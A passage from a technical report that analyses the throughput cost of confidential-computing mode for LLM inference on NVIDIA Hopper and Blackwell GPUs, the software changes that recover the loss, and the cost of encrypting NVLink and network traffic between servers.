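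A test just below full load can also understate the loss. Wang and colleagues measured the 13% loss for Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 requests in progress. At 40 requests, the unprotected server's throughput rose to 1.01 requests per second while the protected server's stayed at 0.84, a loss of 17%.

All four companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, Tinfoil sells protected inference, and Phala and Confidential.ai work in the same market. The low figures for adapted engines on Blackwell come only from these companies. Verma and Drean also published large losses, as did Yin and Wang, so they are less likely to have selected only favourable results. However, their two companies also work on software to reduce those losses.

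Most of the Blackwell figures, including nearly all those from Phala and Tinfoil, come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid repeated the MiniMax tests at 32 requests, so the losses of 1.5% and 2.8 to 3.6% are the best supported of the low figures. Both figures come from tests of one model with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers.

### Length of prompts and answers

Asad and Grunseid varied the length of the answer on eight B200s, with an adapted engine, 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests at once:

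| Answer length | Throughput loss |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

They attribute the trend to communication between GPUs. In prefill, the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt over encrypted links, and the computation has to wait for them. In decode, each exchange is small, and the GPU spends most of its time reading weights from memory. A longer answer has more decode steps, so prefill takes up a smaller share of the total time.

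Each row of the table comes from a single run. At 2,048 tokens, another run with the same settings gave 4.8%, and the repeated tests gave about 3%. The loss therefore probably falls from about 14% to about 3%, rather than to 1%.

Longer prompts do not always reduce the loss. In two further tests, Asad and Grunseid lengthened the prompt from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and kept the answer at 256. The loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% with MiniMax-M2.7, whose attention layers they split across two GPUs, but fell from 11.1% to 1.9% with Qwen3.5-397B, whose attention layers they did not split. They attribute the difference to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which grows with the prompt when the attention layers are split. The tests also used different models and numbers of GPUs, so splitting the attention layers may not explain the whole difference.

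A single GPU has none of this traffic. Zhu and colleagues concluded that longer sequences reduce the loss, but with the 8B model on an H100 it fell only from 7.2% for short sequences to 6.7% for long ones.

### Number of requests and GPUs

With standard vLLM, a heavier load usually reduces the loss. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on B300s and split each layer across either four or eight GPUs. Their figures imply these throughput losses:

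| Requests at once | Four GPUs | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

A larger batch dilutes the fixed delays. Splitting the layers more widely adds exchanges between GPUs, and each exchange takes longer in confidential mode.

With an adapted engine, the loss can instead grow with the load. Asad and Grunseid measured no clear loss for MiniMax-M2.7 with 1 or 8 requests, 3.4% with 16, and 5.4% with both 64 and 128. They say the adapted engine had removed most of the fixed delays, so the remaining loss came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, which took a growing share of each step as the batch grew. The loss in NVIDIA's figures for short prompts also rose, from 2.0% with 4 requests to 7.5% with 128, but then fell to 4.6% with 256.

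Standard SGLang's throughput loss on one GPU rose slightly, from 34% with 16 requests to 39% with 64, because the scheduler still had to wait for each token to reach the CPU.

### Size of the model

Larger models often lose less throughput. On a single H200, Verma and Drean found a loss of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B. But the total number of parameters can be misleading for mixture-of-experts models. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than Mistral-7B because it is larger, but it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it may give the GPU less work than Mistral-7B does.

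Two Gemma models that Yin and Wang tested on a B300 show the effect of faster steps. The time per 1,000 tokens follows from the throughput:

| Model | Unprotected | Confidential mode | Added time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, uses all parameters | 424 ms | 495 ms | 70 ms | 14% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, mixture of experts | 179 ms | 248 ms | 68 ms | 28% |

Confidential mode added almost the same time to both models, but the mixture-of-experts model was more than twice as fast without protection, so it lost twice the share of its throughput. Another reason, according to Yin and Wang, is that choosing experts causes extra small transfers between the CPU and GPU. Their Qwen results offer some support, since confidential mode added 45 ms to the ordinary model and 62 ms to the mixture-of-experts model.

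### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up an answer by guessing several tokens ahead and having the main model check them together, but it also adds exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that the overhead of confidential mode on one Blackwell GPU rose from 21–26% to about 70% with speculative decoding. Yin and Wang measured slowdowns by a factor of 1.30 to 2.42 for a GLM-4.7 model that uses this method, or losses of 23–59%. The loss was largest with a single request.

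Speculative decoding can still speed up inference in confidential mode. If the percentages from Verma and Drean are extra time, confidential mode multiplies the time per token by about 1.25 without speculative decoding and by 1.70 with it. Speculative decoding then helps in confidential mode only if it makes an unprotected server more than 1.70 / 1.25 = 1.36 times as fast. If it makes an unprotected server twice as fast, it would make a confidential one about 1.47 times as fast.

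### Why Blackwell can lose more than Hopper

Encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU have not sped up as much as GPU computation. Yin and Wang measured about 10 GB/s for encrypted copies to an H200 and 11 GB/s to a B300. Because the B300 computes faster, these transfers take up a larger share of each step.

They also ran the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, on both GPUs:

| | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 3,497 tokens/s | 4,522 tokens/s |
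| Confidential mode | 3,106 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Throughput loss | 11% | 21% |
| Added time per 1,000 tokens | 36 ms | 61 ms |

If confidential mode had also added 36 ms on the B300, the loss would have been 14%. The faster GPU therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap, and the rest comes from a larger delay on the B300.

Much of that delay depends on vLLM's overlapped scheduling. In confidential mode, the overlap didn't help the H200 and reduced throughput on the B300. Without it, the B300 reached 4,104 tokens per second in confidential mode and the H200 reached 3,133. Each was about 10% slower than the same GPU's fastest setting without confidential mode. This comparison is approximate because the vLLM versions may have differed.

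Verma and Drean also found that confidential mode made kernel launches about 3.5 times slower on a B300 but only twice as slow on Hopper. They found that on Blackwell it also disables multicast, a feature that lets the switch between GPUs help combine results. Hopper keeps multicast because its security design treats the switch as trusted and leaves NVLink unencrypted, so its smaller loss partly reflects weaker protection.

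Despite its larger percentage loss, the protected B300 (Blackwell) still produced slightly more tokens per second than the unprotected H200 (Hopper) in Yin and Wang's test. On its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" for a full rack of its next generation, Rubin, but the benchmarks discussed here cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

### What a capacity planner can assume

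If each server loses a fraction L of its throughput, the operator must increase the number of servers by a fraction L / (1 − L) to serve the same users. The increase is always larger than the loss. A 10% loss requires 11% more servers, and a 50% loss requires 100% more. The table applies this formula to the measured losses.

| Situation | Measured loss | Extra servers |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, adapted engine, answers of 1,000 tokens or more | 1–8% | 1–9% |
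| Blackwell, adapted engine, answers of about 250 tokens | 2–15% | 2–18% |
| Hopper, standard engine, busy server | Mostly 2–18%, up to 26% | Mostly 2–22%, up to 35% |
| Blackwell, standard engine, busy server | 13–41% | 15–69% |
| Blackwell, standard engine, one request at a time | 41–59% | 69–142% |
| One H100 that often swaps models | 31–41% | 45–70% |

The upper figure for a busy Blackwell server comes from a test by Yin and Wang, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash ran 1.56 to 1.69 times slower in confidential mode with 8,000-token prompts.

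Wang and colleagues advise operators with a single H100 to reserve 15 to 25% more capacity and then test their own workload. For busy servers, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on Hopper and 25 to 30% on Blackwell. A planner running standard vLLM on Blackwell could reasonably assume a 30% loss at first, which would take 43% more servers to offset. With an adapted engine and long answers, 8% is a safer first assumption than the 1 to 3% in the best results, because it covers the loss at every load in NVIDIA's table.

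These figures are useful only until the operator measures the real workload. The test should use typical prompt and answer lengths and raise the load until throughput stops rising on both the protected and the unprotected server. The operator should also set a latency limit, since the wait may become too long for users before the server reaches its maximum throughput. Park and Thans found that the latency overhead was often twice the throughput overhead, even with large batches.

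## Which software changes recover lost inference throughput?

Software changes can recover throughput by using an encrypted link less often and keeping other work from waiting for it, but they cannot speed up the link itself. On a single GPU that holds its whole model, they can cut the throughput loss from more than a third to a few percent. They recover less when several GPUs exchange results, or when data must keep moving between CPU and GPU.

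### Recording more of each step as a CUDA graph

With a CUDA graph, the server incurs the added launch delay once instead of at every launch. In the artificial decode step that Asad and Grunseid wrote, recording all of its roughly 181 launches in a graph reduced the slowdown factor from 2.41 to 1.04, which cut the throughput loss from 58% to 3%.

Production servers gain less because they record each step in pieces, as partial graphs. These graphs still raised the throughput of Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM from 127 to 1,179 tokens per second in confidential mode, and from 246 to 1,772 without it. vLLM uses them by default, so any further gain has to come from recording more of the step.

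The size of that gain is uncertain. Asad and Grunseid recommend full graphs, but Yin and Wang recorded the whole decode step as one graph in vLLM with 128 requests and found it slightly slower than recording the step in pieces, as is usual. At that load, the GPU works long enough on each step to hide most launch delays. Full graphs should help more with few requests, but Yin and Wang did not test that case.

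NVIDIA has also added graphs for prefill to SGLang. With 16 requests on one B200, Asad and Grunseid found that these graphs shortened the mean time to first token from 1,114 to 380 ms in confidential mode and from 1,058 to 355 ms without it. The graphs save almost the same amount of time in both modes, so they do little to close the gap between them.

### Moving the token readback to a worker thread

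In standard SGLang, the blocked token readback stops the scheduler from launching the next step. Verma and Drean explain that the adapted versions of SGLang and TensorRT-LLM run the copy on a separate worker thread. The copy takes as long as before, but the scheduler keeps running and waits only when it needs the token.

Asad and Grunseid found that the worker reduced the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, which matched the unprotected server. Without the worker, the protected server lost about 35% of its throughput.

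In tests of an adapted SGLang running Qwen2.5-72B on one B200, the throughput loss stayed between −0.2% and 0.6% with 1 to 32 requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

Asad and Grunseid describe the overall improvement as a fall in throughput loss from 35–39% to under 1%, but the higher figures come from Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than the 72B model. Each step takes longer on the 72B model, so it would probably have lost less throughput even without the changes. The fall in time per token is better evidence of the worker's effect.

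### Turning off overlapped scheduling in vLLM

Operators of vLLM can avoid part of the same problem with one setting, which turns off asynchronous scheduling. Yin and Wang tested it with Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 at 128 requests:

| | Overlap on (default) | Overlap off |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 4,522 tokens/s | 4,153 tokens/s |
| Confidential mode | 3,550 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

On an unprotected GPU, vLLM can copy the inputs for the next step and the results of the current one at the same time, and this overlap saves 2.9 ms per token. In confidential mode, the copies cannot run at the same time, and the overlap adds 4.2 ms per token, probably because the next step's inputs have to queue behind the current step's results. With the overlap off, vLLM finishes a step, copies back about 512 bytes of tokens and only then prepares the next step, so the two sets of copies don't delay each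 other.

Yin and Wang attribute some of the slowdown to managing an extra command queue. But when they removed that queue and kept the overlap, they saved only 0.7 ms, so waiting is the more likely cause.

Turning off the overlap reduced the throughput loss from 21% to 9%, a recovery of 57%. Yin and Wang put the remaining throughput loss from confidential mode at about 1%, because they compare it with an unprotected server that also has the overlap off. An operator who would otherwise leave the overlap on still loses 9%.

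The setting helped the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B less. It raised throughput from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, compared with 5,282 without protection, and so recovered about a quarter of the loss.

Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that keeps the overlap but moves the blocking wait to a worker thread, as the adapted engines do. They compared it with the setting in a separate series of runs with newly started virtual machines:

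| Requests | Confidential, default | Confidential, overlap off | Confidential, worker thread | Unprotected, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,629 tokens/s | 3,856 tokens/s | 3,942 tokens/s | 4,653 tokens/s |
| 512 | 5,026 tokens/s | 5,004 tokens/s | 5,518 tokens/s | 6,020 tokens/s |

At 512 requests, turning off the overlap did not help, but the worker thread cut the loss from 17% to 8%, closing about half of the gap. Yin and Wang say the patch closes up to 92% of the gap, but their own figures show that 92% is the share of unprotected throughput that the patched server reached. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the runs. On an H200, the same change raised confidential throughput by 6 to 7%.

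### Choosing the right memory and timer

Because pinned memory loses its speed advantage in confidential mode, TensorRT-LLM replaces some of it with ordinary memory. Verma and Drean give this as one reason why TensorRT-LLM loses less throughput than vLLM. *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, gives a possible reason why pinned-memory copies are slow. The driver that manages memory shared between CPU and GPU encrypts and copies data in pinned memory, while a different part of CUDA does this for ordinary memory. The thread gives no speeds for the two routes.

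Serving software also uses an autotuner, which times several versions of the same GPU function and keeps the fastest. Confidential mode restricts the usual timer because precise timings could leak information. Asad and Grunseid found that the restricted timer can even return negative durations. With unreliable timings, the autotuner may pick a slow version. NVIDIA solved this in FlashInfer, a library of GPU functions that SGLang uses, by reading the GPU's global clock instead.

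Neither company reports how much throughput the new timer recovers on its own. Park and Thans found that SGLang's heavy use of autotuning and fixed graphs, which helps on an ordinary server, reduced performance in confidential mode. Inaccurate timings could be part of the reason.

### Loading a model through several contexts

Each CUDA context has limited bandwidth in confidential mode, so Yin and Wang built a loader that copies parts of a model through eight contexts at once. It then assembles the parts inside the GPU, where copies need no encryption. They tested it on a B300 with GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights take up 59 GiB:

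| Loading method | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287.1 s |
| Default loader with eight threads | 56.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36.3 s |
| Eight contexts, kept open and reused | 20.0 s |
| Eight contexts, opened in advance and closed in the background | 8.4 s |

Keeping the contexts open matters because opening and closing eight of them takes about 9 seconds. A version that opened a new context for each of the model's 15 files took 254 seconds.

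Encryption explains little of the original 287-second load time. At the 11.3 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured for one context, the weights would cross the link in under 6 seconds. Most of the time must therefore go to reading the files and copying them in small pieces. Yin and Wang timed the loaders only in confidential mode, but some of the improvement would probably also appear on an unprotected server.

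The effect on throughput depends on how often a server loads a model. A server that loads one every hour would spend 8% of its time loading with the default method and 0.2% with the fastest. The difference is negligible for a server that runs one model for weeks.

### Moving less of the KV cache

Prefill takes a lot of compute, so many servers save the KV cache in CPU memory and reuse it when the same text comes up again. vLLM added a new function for this in version 0.11.0, which Ozeri and Harnik describe in *Inside vLLM's New KV Offloading Connector*. In confidential mode, transfers between GPU and CPU memory are slow in both directions.

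Yin and Wang found that vLLM's default policy sent gigabytes of cache to the CPU but brought back only megabytes. They changed the policy to save a block only after it had appeared twice. On an RTX Pro 6000, this reduced the data sent to the CPU from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and the time to first token for repeated prompts from 1,615 to 544 ms.

In the B300 test that restored about 1.1 GB of cache per request, turning off overlap scheduling also cut the time to first token from 935 to 413 ms, close to the 405 ms of an unprotected server. This test and the earlier one measured latency, so they do not show how much throughput an operator would regain.

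Chunked prefill can also increase traffic. It divides a long prompt into pieces so that the system can continue generating other users' answers between them. Park and Thans found that it increases the overhead of confidential mode because each piece needs another round of encrypted communication.

### Encrypting data before the GPU requests it

When a model does not fit in GPU memory, its weights must cross the link repeatedly. *PipeLLM* measured this with OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB. The serving program FlexGen kept some layers in CPU memory and copied them to the GPU when needed. Confidential mode reduced the transfer rate from about 64 to 6 GB/s and throughput by up to 88%, because the GPU sat idle while the CPU encrypted each layer.

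The researchers' solution is to encrypt the next layer while the GPU is still computing the current one. The difficulty is the message counter that both ends use in the encryption. Data encrypted for message 7 is useless as message 6 or 8. The system therefore has to predict both which data the GPU will need and when it will need it:

1. It picks out weights and cache by their size. These copies are usually larger than 128 KB, while others are mostly below 8 KB.
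2. It predicts the next copy from earlier ones. Layers repeat in a fixed order, and cached data returns either in the order it left or in reverse.
3. It encrypts the predicted data with a slightly higher counter value than it expects to need, which leaves room for small messages in between.
4. It blocks writing to the original data. If the program tries to change the data, the processor raises a fault and the system discards the encrypted copy.
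5. When the program requests the copy, the system checks the address and length. If the counter is still too low, it sends one-byte dummy messages until the value matches. If the counter has already passed that value, the system has to encrypt the data again.

Reusing one encrypted copy of each layer would be simpler, but an attacker could then recognise repeated data or replay an old message.

With FlexGen, the system reduced the throughput loss from 83–88% to less than 19.6%. For vLLM with OPT-30B, which moved only its cache, the performance loss fell from 33–53% to 5–14%, based on latency at rising request rates. Forcing every prediction of the order to fail reduced performance by only about 8%, because the system could still use much of the prepared data.

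The remaining loss comes mainly from copies to the GPU, which are limited to about 40 GB/s even when the CPU has encrypted the data beforehand. That is still far faster than the standard system's 6 GB/s, and was apparently reached without extra contexts. Yin and Wang conclude instead that the secure channels limit each context to about 11 GB/s and that CPU encryption is not the bottleneck. The two studies used different GPUs and drivers, so both could be right about their own systems. But the H100 result suggests that encrypting data in advance could raise bandwidth more than Yin and Wang's explanation allows.

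The method weakens security because an attacker who watches the link can count the dummy messages and learn when the server is moving data and how often its predictions fail. The researchers do not know how useful this information would be. The method recovers little throughput for a model that stays in GPU memory, since it leaves small copies such as token readbacks unchanged.

### Splitting a model across fewer GPUs

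Narrower tensor parallelism reduces the encrypted traffic between GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid split each layer of MiniMax-M2.7 across four B200s instead of eight, the throughput loss fell from about 3% to 1.5%.

Four GPUs reportedly produced 94% of the output of eight, a figure that seems to come from single unprotected runs. In repeated runs in confidential mode, four GPUs produced 2,420 tokens per second and eight produced about 2,500, so four produced 97% as much as eight. Two four-GPU copies of the model could therefore serve nearly twice as many users as one eight-GPU copy. Most of this benefit comes from using the GPUs better and would also exist without protection.

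The model uses only about 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters per token, so the extra GPUs helped little. A model that needs more computation per token may benefit more from eight GPUs, and a very large one may not fit on four. Operators can also give each GPU a full copy of the attention layers and split only the experts across GPUs, which removes the exchanges between GPUs during attention but takes more memory.

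### Which releases contain the fixes?

In mid-2026, operators who wanted the low losses generally needed a pre-release or a modified version of their serving software:

- **TensorRT-LLM:** NVIDIA added the worker thread for two kinds of speculative decoding, and the new timer for the autotuner, in pre-release 1.3.0rc7 in March 2026. In late July the latest stable version was still 1.2.1, according to NVIDIA's *tensorrt-llm 1.2.1* (2026). Verma and Drean used a later pre-release, 1.3.0rc18.
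- **SGLang:** NVIDIA tested version 0.5.12 with two extra code changes, one to SGLang and one to FlashInfer. Asad and Grunseid still measured losses of 34 to 39% with the standard version 0.5.13, so that release did not solve the readback problem.
- **vLLM:** Versions 0.21 and 0.22 had no general fix when Verma and Drean tested them. The code in vLLM's *gpu model runner*, a page of its documentation, starts a background copy and waits for it later, which works poorly when the copy itself blocks. Operators can turn off the overlap, and Verma and Drean report that their own early changes reduced the overhead for a Gemma model by 40% in some experiments.

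Verma and Drean expect NVIDIA to move some of these fixes into its driver, so operators would no longer need special versions of the serving software. Until then, operators should check that their serving software release includes the readback worker before planning for a throughput loss of only a few percent.

### What software cannot remove

Once the readback no longer blocks the scheduler, most of the remaining loss on a multi-GPU server comes from traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that where the adapted server was still slower than the unprotected one, its GPUs were busier, which they take as a sign that the GPUs were handling encrypted traffic rather than waiting for the CPU. Engineers can reduce the traffic by splitting the model differently, but they cannot turn off the encryption without giving up the protection.

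Software can only partly make up for the loss of multicast on Blackwell. NVIDIA changed one SGLang function to use ordinary shared GPU memory so that it could still combine two operations in one kernel, but the additions still have to run on the GPUs instead of in the switch.

Some traffic between CPU and GPU is also unavoidable. Yin and Wang found that their mixture-of-experts model still lost about 5% with the overlap off in both modes, which they attribute to small transfers for choosing experts. Weights and cache that do not fit on the GPU must also cross the encrypted link, and only new hardware support such as TDISP would remove the bounce buffers there.

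## What does it cost to encrypt the links between GPUs and between servers?

On a server with Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode reduces NVLink's raw bandwidth by 11 to 18% and adds about 11 microseconds to a small transfer. Between servers, network cards with built-in encryption can run at close to full speed. But confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and a network card, and the detour through the CPU probably slows transfers far more than the encryption does.

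### NVLink on Hopper and Blackwell

In an eight-GPU server, NVLink runs through switch chips called NVSwitches. Hopper does not encrypt NVLink. Its Protected PCIe setting assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says in *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* that leaving out NVLink encryption improves performance. Operators who want protected traffic between H100s have to send it through the host, as *Confidential LLM Inference* points out, and that route is much slower.

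Protected PCIe can also waste GPUs. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver version 580 (NVIDIA, 2025), a confidential virtual machine can have either one Hopper GPU or all eight. A customer who needs two connected GPUs therefore has to take eight. Blackwell's multi-GPU mode is more flexible. Yin and Wang divided a B300 server into groups of GPUs for separate customers, and each group can have one, two, four or eight GPUs. The host still manages the shared switches, and a customer cannot yet use attestation to check the management software or the routes it sets.

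Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at or near full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Software support came later. Driver 580 limited Blackwell to one GPU per confidential virtual machine, but a user in the thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590.

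### Bandwidth between GPUs

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink on four B200 GPUs. Some tests used the GPUs' copy engines, and others used their computing units. They also timed two collective operations with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. In an all-to-all, each GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Mixture-of-experts models use this operation to send tokens to their experts.

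| Test | Unprotected | Confidential mode | Bandwidth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy engines, reading | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12% |
| Copy engines, writing | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 11% |
| Copy engines, both directions | 18,471 GB/s | 16,411 GB/s | 11% |
| Computing units, reading | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18% |
| Computing units, writing | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% |
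| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% |

The first five rows are probably totals over all 12 sender-receiver pairs, which would mean about 764 GB/s for one unprotected pair in the first row.

Asad and Grunseid report a 10% bandwidth loss for the two collective operations, but their own figures give 16% and 13%, which means transfers take 19% and 15% longer. They explain the 10% by saying that NCCL hides part of the overhead by overlapping transfers. The recalculated losses are about the same as those for plain copies, so there is little sign of such hiding.

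Verma and Drean found a similar loss on B300s, which lost 11% of their bandwidth for large transfers in confidential mode. Hopper GPUs lost 6%, even though they do not encrypt NVLink traffic. If the other overheads of confidential mode are the same on B300s, encryption accounts for only about half of their 11% loss.

Software faults can reduce throughput as much as encryption does. According to NVIDIA's release notes, version 2.26.2 of NCCL slowed some applications by up to 10% in Protected PCIe mode. The next version fixed the problem.

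Even with encryption, NVLink is much faster than the route between CPU and GPU. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s inside a confidential virtual machine, about 45 times the speed of a copy from the CPU through one context.

### The fixed delay for each exchange

In Asad and Grunseid's test, the time for a small write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. Suppose a model passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token at each layer. Combining the delays above with the copy-engine read bandwidth for one pair of GPUs gives these estimates:

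| Exchange | Size | Unprotected | Confidential mode | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 32 requests | 0.5 MB | 4.4 µs | 15.3 µs | 3.5 |
| Prefill, 8,192 tokens | 134 MB | 179 µs | 214 µs | 1.2 |

Asad and Grunseid list the delay as an effect of NVLink encryption, but they tested only Blackwell. Verma and Drean compared Blackwell and Hopper, using messages of up to 1 MB. Confidential mode added 10 to 15 µs per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 µs on Hopper. Encryption cannot cause the delay on Hopper, so it is probably not the main cause on Blackwell either. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to preparation by the GPU's secure firmware before each exchange, but they could not confirm this because the firmware is closed.

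Kernel launches are another possible cause. Confidential mode adds about 12 µs to each launch on a B200, close to the 10.8 µs it adds to a small write. If every exchange in these tests needed its own launch, the launch would explain most of the delay, and recording the exchanges in a CUDA graph would remove it.

Asad and Grunseid's inference results fit this explanation. With one request on eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 needed about 5.8 ms per token without protection. With tensor parallelism, 50 exchanges with 10.8 µs of extra delay each would add 0.54 ms per token, or 9%, but the adapted server showed no clear slowdown. Either the CUDA graph removed the delay or the GPUs did other work during it. Timing the same exchange inside and outside a CUDA graph would show which. Verma and Drean expect the delay to be hard to reduce in software, but the adapted server's result suggests that an adapted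 engine can already avoid most of it.

### Losing the switch's help with additions

On Blackwell, confidential mode also disables multicast, the feature that lets an NVSwitch do part of an all-reduce. With multicast, each GPU sends its numbers to the switch, which adds them up and sends the total back to every GPU. This reduces traffic and frees the GPUs for other computation.

A Blackwell switch in confidential mode receives only encrypted numbers, so it cannot add them during an all-reduce. When a switch does the adding, each GPU sends its data once. In a ring all-reduce with eight GPUs, each GPU sends 14 chunks, each an eighth of its data, for a total of 1.75 times its data. GPUs that have to return to the ring therefore send 75% more bytes, a larger change than the 11 to 18% loss of bandwidth.

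The effect on real throughput is unknown, because neither company tested multicast separately. In Asad and Grunseid's figures, the all-reduce lost only 3 percentage points more than the all-to-all, which benefits little from the switch. That could mean multicast makes little difference on four GPUs, or the unprotected run did not use it.

Verma and Drean add that some GPU functions use multicast for only a small part of their work but cannot run without it. The serving software then falls back to slower functions and loses the original functions' other optimisations. Verma and Drean advise programmers to rewrite such functions without multicast.

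Sources conflict on whether Hopper also loses multicast. Verma and Drean say it does not, but NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) and the release notes for driver 580 both list the multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode. Verma and Drean used the newer driver 595, so NVIDIA may have added support by then. If Hopper does lose multicast, that loss cannot explain why Blackwell loses more throughput than Hopper.

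### Why ordinary encryption misses traffic between servers

Most network encryption runs on the CPU. TLS, which protects web traffic, encrypts data in the program or the operating system's kernel, and the usual form of IPsec encrypts packets in the kernel before they reach the network card. RDMA traffic takes a different route:

1. The program registers an area of memory with the network card.
2. For each transfer, it puts a short request in a queue and signals the card.
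3. The card reads the data directly from memory and sends it.
4. The receiving card writes the data directly into the other server's memory.

The kernel never handles RDMA traffic, so kernel encryption doesn't protect it. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) gives the example of a service that runs prefill and decode on separate servers and sends the KV cache between them unencrypted. Someone with a network tap, a compromised switch or access as another customer could read the cache.

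An operator could send the data through the kernel instead, but would lose the speed of RDMA. On a 40 Gbit/s card, *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) measured 37.2 Gbit/s and a latency of 0.74 µs with RDMA. With TCP, the standard protocol that the kernel handles, it measured 21.6 Gbit/s and 8.95 µs, even without encryption.

A program could also encrypt the data on the CPU and then send it by RDMA. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents a research design for a programmable network card, tested this method. With very large transfers, all 16 cores of a server processor reached about 3,600 MB/s, or 29% of the capacity of a 100 Gbit/s link. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to how the CPU waited for new data in their test.

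Encryption in a programmable switch was even slower. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* reports at most 1.9 Gbit/s with 128-byte payloads, and the switch became the bottleneck at higher rates. Of the methods in these studies, only encryption in the network card comes close to the speed of the link.

### What each network protocol protects

Four protocols can encrypt traffic on an Ethernet network, and network cards can do the work for all of them:

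| Protocol | What it encrypts | Where the keys are | Where data is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Each link separately | At both ends of every link, including in switches | In the servers and inside every switch |
| IPsec | IP packets between two endpoints, across any switches in between | In the kernel or the network card at each endpoint | In the servers |
| PSP, developed by Google | Individual connections between servers | In the network cards, which derive keys for incoming traffic from a master key | In the servers |
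| Ultra Ethernet's security layer (TSS) | Ultra Ethernet's own RDMA traffic, separated by job or customer | In the network cards, with separate keys for each group | In the servers |

MACsec requires the operator to trust every switch, because each one decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the next link. IPsec avoids this but does not distinguish one job from another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* therefore recommends combining MACsec, IPsec and TSS. The article promotes products from Rambus, a company that sells chip designs for all three.

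TSS, the newest of the four, is part of Ultra Ethernet, a networking standard for AI clusters first released in June 2025. TSS's design draws on IPsec and PSP, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, which also promotes Rambus products.

The choice of protocol depends on the network. Many clusters use RoCE, a form of RDMA over Ethernet. Version 2 of RoCE puts the data inside ordinary IP packets (*The Life of a Token*, 2026), so IPsec can protect it. Version 1 doesn't use IP packets, so it needs MACsec. TSS works only with Ultra Ethernet's own protocol. InfiniBand is a separate kind of network, and none of these four protocols covers its native traffic.

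If the network card does the encrypting, data crosses PCIe unencrypted before reaching it. Network encryption therefore protects against someone who taps a cable but not against a cloud operator who controls the server, so it is not enough on its own for confidential mode.

### How fast is encryption in a network card?

Encryption makes each packet longer. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes, half for a header and half for a tag that exposes tampering. Those 32 bytes are 0.8% of a 4,096-byte payload, the largest that RoCE allows in one packet, and 12.5% of a 256-byte payload. An IPsec tunnel adds roughly 55 bytes, or 1.3% of a 4,096-byte payload.

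Encrypting large transfers barely slows a job. If a job spends 20% of each step waiting for the network and MACsec lengthens those transfers by 0.8%, the step takes 0.16% longer.

The card must also encrypt fast enough. Lawo, Abu Bakar and colleagues, in *Future Data Centers*, connected two 100 Gbit/s data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. The cards encrypted traffic with IPsec and AES-256, and the researchers varied the maximum packet size:

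| Packet size | Encrypted throughput |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 34 Gbit/s |
| 128 bytes | 58 Gbit/s |
| 256 bytes | 73 Gbit/s |
| 512 bytes | 95 Gbit/s |
| 1,024 bytes or more | 100 Gbit/s |

The cards handled about 66 million packets per second with 64-byte packets and about 57 million with 128-byte packets. The similar rates suggest that the number of packets limited the cards more than the number of bytes. AI jobs send most of their data in large packets, so the last row is the most relevant for gradients and KV caches.

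The result is evidence that two cards can encrypt the traffic between them at full speed at 100 Gbit/s. The paper has no unencrypted results for comparison, so the cards might also have slowed down with small packets without encryption. The paper is about confidential AI training, but the researchers used traffic from a test generator and did not train a model. Three of the seven authors work at NVIDIA, which makes the tools they used to program the cards. Rambus offers designs for up to 1.6 Tbit/s, but its articles contain no measurements.

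The added latency can also be small. In *RoCE BALBOA*, encryption took 25 nanoseconds, and the card could still fill its 100 Gbit/s link. If encryption and decryption each take that long, a ring all-reduce among 1,024 GPUs, which needs 2,046 steps, would take about 0.1 ms longer. MACsec would add more latency because it encrypts and decrypts the data again on every link.

### When the card does not take over the work

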